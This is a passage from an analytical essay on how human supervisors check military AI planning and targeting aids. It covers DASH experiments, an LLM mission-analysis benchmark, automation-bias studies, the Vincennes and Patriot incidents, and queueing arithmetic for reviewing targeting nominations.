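These statements may all be true. Software can be as accurate as people and still make many mistakes if people make many too. An "80% solution" could also count as viable if the judges allowed small repairs. Neither release explains who judged the options, what rule they applied or whether they knew which ones came from software, so the 97 percent is hard to interpret.

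Claude's example of a bad option was using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he blames the two-week schedule for leaving too little time to build in checks. Such an option looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't think about the weather. Ten options may also be less of a safeguard than they seem, since a tool that ignores clouds may make the same mistake in all ten. The simulation didn't fully include weather in any of the 2025 experiments, and people introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the tests may have missed some errors of this kind.

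The DASH 3 result is also not a good general comparison of software and planners. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, and people forgot some of what they had read. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. Somebody at a real headquarters would have to do that work, or the tool might perform much worse. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force team counts in producing an executable plan.

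After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions and more viable options (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He did not say what share of the options were viable. In July, teams built more tools for drafting courses of action. An officer cited in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* said the programme's design lets successful tools move to classified networks for operational use. That makes the missing details about viability more important.

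### What is missing from a machine's mission analysis

In *MA-Bench* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues tested 20 language models on mission analysis and gave much more detail about how they judged quality. Most of the team work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they published the documents, the models' briefs and every grade for others to check.

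Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The documents included some unconfirmed reports and some figures that didn't match. Each model had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by the experts, about 126 per crisis.

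The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, which leaves about 48 wrong or missing in an average crisis. Models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that needed inference. They listed the limits on an operation well but were poor at working out what the commander would need to know or decide later.

At least 60 percent of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but wrote only "willing regional partners". A supervisor would probably accept this phrase, although the staff can't plan flights or port visits without knowing which countries are willing. To notice the omission, the supervisor needs either the original documents or a separate list of what the brief should contain.

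The models also made about four mistakes per brief from a list the experts had prepared. One mistake on the list was treating an unconfirmed report as fact, as the river plan does in its claim about the enemy. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these mistakes but ranked only fifth for coverage, so a brief with few errors may still leave out a lot.

To check the grades, four trained planners graded a sample of 190 items. The grading model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the items that had one. The planners split two against two on 26 items, so even trained people disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement. Agreement was weakest on wrong moves, so the figure of four wrong moves per brief is less certain than the finding about omissions.

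The planners didn't see the original documents or rate the briefs as a whole. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, because that takes a planning team a week or more. The 62 percent figure therefore doesn't show that models are worse than people, and a tired staff might miss just as much. A supervisor can still use the result to see what kind of mistake to look for.

It is also compatible with the 97 percent from DASH 3. The Air Force gave its tools a defined problem and counted how many of their options would work, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave theirs a pile of documents and counted what the tools left out. A tool could do very well on the Air Force's measure without ever proposing the upstream bridge.

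### Whether a staff understands a plan it did not build

Planners value planning partly for what they learn while doing it. A staff that accepted a correct draft of the river crossing would have the same order as a staff that worked it out, but might not know why the tanks go by raft, which times are tight or which alternatives were rejected.

The difference would matter if something went wrong. Suppose the rafts start at 21:00 and one breaks down at 01:00, when 48 tanks are across and 42 are waiting. The other raft moves six tanks an hour, so it will finish at 08:00, three hours after first light. A staff that had considered the upstream bridge and rejected it because of the fuel would remember it. Sending the 42 tanks that way would use 16,800 litres of extra fuel and get them across and back by about 05:20. A staff that had never heard of the bridge would have to find it on the map, check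 its weight limit and work out the timing. It could ask the software for a new plan, but would then have to check that plan under much greater time pressure.

Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed in laboratory experiments in 1978 that people remember words better if they generate them than if they read them. Remembering a word is very different from understanding a brigade's river crossing, so this is only modest evidence that drafting a plan helps people understand it. The official accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 don't report any test of whether operators could later adapt a plan that software had drafted. The organisers could fairly easily add one by giving some crews a machine's plan and having others build their own, then breaking a raft an hour later and comparing how the crews cope.

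Soldiers routinely carry out plans they didn't make. Battalions receive their orders from the brigade, and night shifts take over from day shifts. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation partly so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. A battalion officer can usually call someone at brigade and ask why the tanks aren't using the other bridge. But if software drafted the plan and the staff only approved it, there may be nobody who can answer, and the software's explanation may be invented.

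Building a plan by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process* introduces a handbook meant to reverse "negative MDMP trends" from training exercises, and reminds staffs that the process is more than checking boxes. This suggests that some staffs go through all the steps without learning much.

Supporters of machine drafting can reply that the staff will still wargame the draft, and that this restores the understanding. In a wargame, one officer describes the brigade's moves and another responds as the enemy, turn by turn. Playing the river crossing properly would probably expose several of its problems. The engineer would object when the first tank reached the bridge, and the officer playing the enemy would ask why the reserve has to wait until noon. Everyone would learn how the parts of the plan depend on one another.

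This seems a good reply if the staff does it. But people took only about 19 minutes to draft plans in DASH 3, so software could save at most that much, while a thorough wargame may take hours. A headquarters that adopted the software to save time may be tempted to shorten the wargame, and its staff would lose more understanding that way than by letting software draft the plans. A wargame also tests only the options already proposed, so the staff could wargame all three versions of the crossing without anyone mentioning the upstream bridge.

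Software may take over parts of the wargame too. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to research on automating the analysis of courses of action in wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform wargames. If the same model drafts the plan and plays the enemy, it may assume in both roles that the enemy's reserve stays in place until noon. A staff could reduce this risk by letting software do the calculations for each turn while an officer decides what the enemy does.

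A staff could also give software smaller parts of the plan. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people can still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An engineer officer can tell whether a raft schedule is roughly right, but would find a complete brigade plan much harder to judge. The staff would put the parts together itself and learn how they fit, though it would lose some of the software's speed.

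## The mental work of checking and how it fails

To carry out the checks described so far, a supervisor needs enough attention, knowledge and time. When the software nominates the launcher at the edge of the wood, the supervisor has to notice that the nomination needs a closer look, recall what is happening around the wood, form a view of the object, compare that view with the software's output, and decide, often with more nominations waiting. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how these steps fail, mostly in aircraft, industrial plants and hospitals.

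### Attention and situation awareness

Noticing a wrong output is hard because wrong outputs may be rare and look much like right ones. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this to the operators of automated plants. She argued that designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation, which people also do unreliably. Automation may therefore expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them.

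A supervisor working through a queue is busier than Mackworth's watchers, and being busy causes a different problem. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described how people with several tasks take attention away from the automated one because it seldom seems to need it. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone didn't stop it. Some people looked at information that contradicted the automation without taking it in. So even if a log shows that a supervisor opened an image, he or she may not have taken in what it showed.

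People catch the fewest errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Better software can still lead to better results, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of 100 outputs and its supervisor catches six of the errors, so four get through. A better tool is wrong in 4 of 100, and its more relaxed supervisor catches one, so three get through. The headquarters with the better tool makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisor contributes less and will struggle to catch the extra errors if the tool gets worse, for instance because the enemy has started to build decoys.

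To recall the context, the supervisor needs what psychologists call situation awareness. Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For the launcher, this might mean knowing that a friendly patrol is in the area, realising that it could have seen the vehicle, and expecting the patrol to reach the wood before the aircraft does. Debra Jones and Endsley later classified errors from aviation incident reports and found that about three quarters were failures of perception. Pilots more often lacked or overlooked a piece of information than misunderstood what they had.

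People build this awareness partly by doing the work, so they may lose it when software does the work. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in at short notice doesn't have that time, and also needs a moment to switch from monitoring to acting (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Similarly, a supervisor who sees only finished nominations may know a lot about the launcher and very little about the village two kilometres away, because nothing there has produced a nomination.

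### Anchoring on the software's answer

The supervisor's own view is a useful check only if it differs from what the software would have suggested. In an experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. People had started from a number they knew to be random and adjusted too little. A box marked "launcher" is a far more reasonable starting point than a random number, so it may influence the supervisor more.

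A supervisor who has seen the label "launcher" will also tend to look for a launcher's features. They see the long shape behind the cab as a missile tube, but would have seen a crane if the label had been "crane". When they then compare their own reading of the image with the label, the two agree largely because the label shaped the reading.

When the views disagree, the supervisor must choose between them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task when the computer makes the decision because it can weigh more factors than a person. The supervisor cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. It is also unclear why human judgement that was too weak to make the decision should be good enough to overrule the computer. Her argument is strongest for plans that combine thousands of variables. It is weaker for the launcher, because a person may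 recognise a crane truck even if the software has examined more pixels.

Rank and time pressure can also influence the decision. In a 2024 concept note for the UK government, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle warn that a rigid military hierarchy may encourage deference to authority, and that urgency affects the speed and accuracy of human decisions. If a commander is known to trust the software, a junior analyst who refuses a nomination is disagreeing with the commander as well as the software. Refusing also takes more effort, because the analyst usually has to give a reason instead of clicking once to accept.

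### Skills that fade

A supervisor may lose the ability to form an independent view. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. She thought thinking skills also deteriorate, since people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they most need the skill.

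Bainbridge also noticed that the loss of skill can be delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and could draw on skills that their successors would never acquire. The first analysts to check Maven's detections had likewise spent years searching drone video themselves. Analysts who join now may learn to confirm the boxes Maven draws before they have learned to find vehicles on their own. Bainbridge's evidence came mainly from manual control, so it is uncertain how quickly image analysts lose their skill, but a headquarters could find out by occasionally testing them on unmarked video.

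### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the best direct test of people with military training. It describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to an online experiment. The 236 who completed it received a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

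Each person had to judge from the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

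The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones an identifying feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
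| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, by either measure. The two measures give different percentages because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. About half the rounds should have had wrong advice, so a fairer calculation is

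20 / 258 ≈ 7.8% for cadets

143 / 796 ≈ 18.0% for civilians

The adjusted figures come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong, controlling for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI and background in AI. They are almost the same as these simple ratios. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count them as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But if about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 refusals would be a rate of 89 percent. Most of these were probably not refusals, because the cadets got 77 percent right in practice. In most rounds with correct advice, they would already have had the right answer and no reason to switch.

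According to the paper, the analysis kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But it has 516 rounds, and about 524 would be expected before any such filter (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The 44 and 45 percent therefore seem to include many people who simply agreed with the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that someone may not switch because they are confident in their first answer rather than because they distrust the system.

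The cadets may even have been better than the civilians at using good advice. When the advice was correct, the cadets switched to a correct answer in about 11 percent of rounds and the civilians in about 10 percent, even though the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. Settling this would require knowing how often each group's first answer was wrong.

Calling it aversion is also problematic. There were two possible answers and the AI advice was right only about half the time, so over the whole experiment it was no better than chance. Someone who always ignored it would have lost nothing on average. The participants didn't know this, and many reasonably assumed that a tested algorithm would do better than guessing.

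### What the comparison can show about training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more wary of it. On balance they disagreed that AI was more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Caring about testing seems healthy, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

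The groups differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to training. The civilians were right 52 percent of the time in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, although they had no time limit. Some may not have understood the task or been trying. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first guess to an algorithm's answer. The regression controls for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of how well someone understands a task. Cadets who volunteer for an experiment run through their own course may also be more conscientious.

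Attitudes to advice from AI may also have changed in the three years between the surveys, after millions of people used chatbots that confidently gave them wrong answers. The researchers are right that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but that doesn't rule out a change in attitudes. Surveying a new civilian sample would be the simplest way to find out.

The experiment also tested only commission errors, one of the two forms of automation bias. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a crane truck as a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, such as overlooking a real launcher that the system didn't box. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the researchers couldn't measure omission errors. These may well be the more common kind for supervisors, who see few of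 the unflagged cases.

The civilians were part of a sample of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a new supervisor more likely to rely on the software.

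However, the curve measures switching rather than error, and someone who switches to a right answer isn't showing bias. Background also explains very little of the variation between individuals. People switched more often in the harder rounds, but these had both less time and more obscured images, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Participants who had done well during practice were generally less willing to switch. This is sensible if they are good at the task, but it could be a problem for a supervisor whose skill has faded, who may still be confident.

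### Why some people deferred much more

Other experimenters have found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each round, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could be wrong but did not tell them that its opinions were random.

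When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from an initial 72 percent to 54 percent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 percent online. Making the robot look or behave more like a person had at most a small effect. Participants changed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements even with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

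The results differ from those of the aircraft experiment partly because the studies counted different rounds. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point figures include rounds in which the person's first answer and the advice were both wrong. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as they were in practice, the cadets would have faced about 199 rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, and switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them (10 percent). The civilians would have faced about 414 such rounds and switched in 143 (35 percent). These rough estimates bring the civilians' rate much closer to that of Holbrook's participants, but the cadets' rate is still far below both.

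The rest may be due to the evidence participants had. In the easier aircraft rounds, the image contained the answer and they had a guide to compare it with. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared, so looking longer at the image couldn't help. Participants had only their memory, and they rated their confidence in it at about 55 percent. Those who gave in to the robot had been less sure (49 percent) than those who held out (66 percent). Deferring to another opinion is reasonable when you can't remember, but participants wrongly assumed that the robot knew better, and without feedback they couldn't discover their mistake.

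The task's designers stress that it doesn't resemble real military target identification, and none of the participants took part as experts. But some supervisors are in the same position as these participants. For example, an analyst who glimpsed a vehicle before the drone turned away now has nothing to compare the software's label with.

People can also defer when there is no fact to check. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers or civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets (48 percent) changed their choice, with almost no difference between the robot and human groups. When the assistant then recommended protecting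 civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The dilemma has no correct answer, and reconsidering after hearing a good argument is part of thinking, so the cadets' changes of mind aren't automation bias in the usual sense. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, cadets who can stick to their own judgement about the shape of a wing when an algorithm disagrees may be much easier to sway on whether an attack is worth the losses. A supervisor checking whether a plan serves the commander's purpose makes judgements of the second kind.

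All three experiments probably underestimate anchoring. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, which is the step supervisors are most likely to skip. A supervisor usually sees the box and the label from the beginning.

### When checking takes effort

Walker and Smeddle give the example of a driver, who can easily check a navigation instruction by looking out of the window for the street sign. Confirming that a building is still a headquarters is harder, and may require a new image, a second agency and half a day.

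Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments in health care and other fields. Human-factors researchers had mostly thought that automation bias arose when people did several things at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people with a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which the advice was hard to verify. They concluded that the bias is associated with mental load, whatever its source, but warned that few of the studies had tested whether the effect was statistically significant compared with working without the aid.

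*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, published in the same year, only partly supports them. Participants prescribed drugs using software that sometimes missed a dangerous prescription or gave a false warning. They made both omission and commission errors, and acted on the false warnings more than half the time, but harder cases and interruptions made no difference. The load may not have varied enough to matter, or people may skip verification as soon as it takes noticeable effort, in which case extra difficulty changes little.

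The participants' behaviour favours the second explanation. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, looked at whether participants consulted the drug references provided on their computer. Fewer people opened the relevant reference when the software gave incorrect help than when they had no software, and those who spent less time reading made more errors. Many participants therefore never examined the evidence, rather than examining it and being persuaded by the software.

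Outside the laboratory, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and about 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians were qualified and had the trace in front of them, which is some evidence that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports similar results from a randomised trial in which physicians used a language model.

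Even with these failures, people may do better with the aids than without them. They made far fewer mistakes when the prescribing software correctly warned of an error. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, likewise found that most studies of decision support showed better performance overall, but also new kinds of error. A fair test of a supervisor and a tool therefore has to count both the errors the tool prevents and those it introduces.

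Language models may make verification harder still, because a page of their advice contains many claims and seldom shows where each came from. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 answers from language models, including advice on whether to engage or withdraw from a ship. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged only 2.4 for how clearly they conveyed their sources, assumptions or reasoning, but between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and being easy to act on. The raters agreed very little, especially about explanations and sources. Two supervisors given the same answer might therefore disagree about whether it makes sense, even if both are paying attention.

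### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The crew fired the missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Adm. William Fogarty, supports a somewhat different reading. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder signals, but largely left the crew to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending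 towards the ship, and one had reported a military code associated with F-14s.

The investigators found that the system had worked as designed. They thought the military code might have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the flight had taken off, because an operator had not moved the area his equipment was reading signals from. Once somebody had said "F-14", others seem to have interpreted later information to match. Fogarty's report calls this "scenario fulfillment" and suggests that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part.

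The crew anchored on a colleague's mistaken report and then misread or misreported numbers that would have corrected it, rather than weighing a recommendation and rejecting it. The mistake was easier to make because they were already under attack and knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The captain depended on what his crew told him because the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. To see that the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller display, which is simple in a quiet room but harder during an attack.

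The case shows why it is unsafe to assume that a person will correct a machine. The data were correct, but people misinterpreted them. The airliner might have been saved if the captain had known what the instruments showed and had more confidence in them.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in organisations that routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

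The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met broad criteria for such missiles. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

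The crew were fully trained, but their training was in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Their battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so they couldn't see the wider airspace picture, which might have shown a returning aircraft. They had very little to check the classification against, like Holbrook's participants after the symbols had gone.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the crews were "trained to trust the system's software". Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's own bias from a fault in the organisation's procedures. If an organisation tells people in its procedures to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those who wrote the procedures. This fits the Patriot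 case, where a less biased operator might have fired too.

The designers had prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person to think could be fatal. In Iraq, the task force noted, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If a system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile in only one of every 10,000 sorties, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew that had trained mainly on real threats would have had no reason to expect so many false alarms.

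## How many outputs a person can check

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was heading for them. A supervisor who checks target nominations can have just as little time because there are too many nominations for the people on duty. Simple arithmetic shows how much time each nomination gets and roughly how many errors will get through.

### Load and queues

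Suppose λ outputs arrive each hour, a proper check takes t hours, and c supervisors are on duty. Their load is

load = λt / c

If 60 nominations arrive each hour, each check takes two minutes (1/30 of an hour) and two supervisors are on duty, the load is 60 × 1/30 / 2 = 1. The supervisors can barely keep up, and only if they never take a break.

If 90 nominations arrive each hour, the load is 1.5. If the supervisors still spend two minutes on each check, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, and by the end of an eight-hour shift a new nomination waits four hours. They can keep up by cutting each check to 80 seconds or by leaving a third of the nominations unchecked. With a human on the loop, the software proceeds with the unchecked nominations instead of holding them as it would with a human in the loop.

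Loads below 1 also cause delays, because outputs tend to arrive in bunches. For one supervisor, if outputs arrive at random and checks vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = t × load / (1 − load)

With two-minute checks, the average wait is 2 minutes at a load of 0.5, 8 minutes at 0.8 and 38 minutes at 0.95. A truck-mounted launcher can drive away in 38 minutes, so supervisors will feel pressure to hurry well before the load reaches 1.

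The typical length of a check can also mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 nominations need two minutes each and the other five need three hours each, because someone has to get a new image. The five hard cases take up more than 80 percent of the total 1,090 minutes. A headquarters that plans for two minutes per nomination will have nobody free for those five.

### Errors that get through

If the system produces N outputs, a share e of them are wrong, and a supervisor catches a wrong output with probability d, the number of wrong outputs that pass is

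N × e × (1 − d)

If 5 percent of 1,000 outputs are wrong, there are 50 errors. A supervisor who catches 80 percent of them misses 10. If haste lowers the catch rate to 30 percent, the supervisor misses 35.

Now suppose the developers cut the system's error rate to 2 percent, but it also produces five times as many outputs.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Errors that pass if d = 0.8 | Errors that pass if d = 0.3 |
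|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Improved system | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | 70 |

With the improved system, supervisors miss 20 errors instead of 10, even if they check as carefully as before. If the extra volume also makes them hasty, they miss 70. To keep the number at 10 with five times the volume, the developers would have to cut the error rate to 1 percent if supervisors are careful, or to about 0.3 percent if they are hasty.

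Whether to judge the system by the number of errors or by their share depends on how many of the targets the military would have attacked without the software. With careful supervisors, the share of all outputs that are wrong but pass the check falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. It is reasonable to judge by that share if the military would have attacked all 5,000 targets anyway, on worse information. The total number of errors is the better measure if the other 4,000 attacks happen only because the software makes them possible. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, raises the possibility that efficient targeting will lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

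The formula leaves out correct outputs that a supervisor wrongly refuses, and anything the system failed to flag.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed much of the Maven Smart System's targeting function through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) claims in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps's 20-person cell matched the 2,000-person cell of 2003, which is a slightly weaker claim than Vice Adm. Whitworth's. Kahn and colleagues describe this as cutting the time needed by a factor of 100, but the figures compare numbers of people, not times.

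Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps and watched a development exercise in June 2023. Her report deliberately leaves out operational details, so it cannot show how many of the cell's decisions were right.

It also describes a goal. Army leaders hope that firing units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which includes both choosing and dismissing targets. The report does not say that 20 people would make all of them. If they did, each decision would get

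20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. If three people had to look at each decision in turn, they would have 24 seconds each. To give every decision ten minutes, the cell would need about 167 people on duty. These are illustrations of what the goal would require, and nobody has reported that the corps works this way.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a different wording of the goal, which is to help "a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the interval between decisions across the whole organisation, and it would be the time available for each check only if a single commander had to do all the checking.

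An average of 72 seconds could also be less alarming than it sounds. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions are dismissals that take 20 seconds each, they use five hours. That leaves the cell 15 working hours for the 100 targets it chooses, or nine minutes each. The main risk of the quick dismissals is that the cell overlooks real launchers.

The corps operated well below the goal when it supported Ukraine. According to Kraus, it shared 70 possible targets with the Ukrainians on some days and 267 on the busiest day. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had about 54 minutes of working time for each of those 267. But the people in the cell presumably also examined many possible targets that they did not share. If they examined 20 for each one they shared, they would have had less than three minutes for each.

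Daily averages also don't show how quickly single cases moved. Katrina Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it. C4ISRNET reports that in the exercises the corps now completes a target pass in under a minute. Any check of the target within that minute is short, but a supervisor may also have examined it earlier.

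### What it means to process 5,000 targets

Manson's daily figures for Maven as a whole are much larger than the corps's totals for Ukraine. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites her for the claim that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. If ten supervisors were on duty at all times, which would take at least 30 people in eight-hour shifts, they would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day. That is 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000.

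The number of supervisors is invented, and "process" could mean several things. The software may have run 5,000 objects through one of its own steps, people may have opened 5,000 nominations, or commanders may have approved 5,000 targets. Only the second meaning directly gives the number of outputs supervisors have to check. The figure also describes the system's capacity, which may be well above what it handles on a normal day.

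CSIS reports a similar increase. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But CSIS took this from Manson's book, so this may well be the same claim rather than independent confirmation.

Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the processes that lead to a decision and do not find targets in images. If the models shorten the paperwork on each nomination, more nominations reach the supervisor per hour, and each should take about as long to check as before. But a former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. An output of this kind replaces many small ones, so λ falls, but t can rise greatly. If one summary draws on 3,000 detections, a supervisor who spent two seconds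 on each would need 100 minutes to check it.

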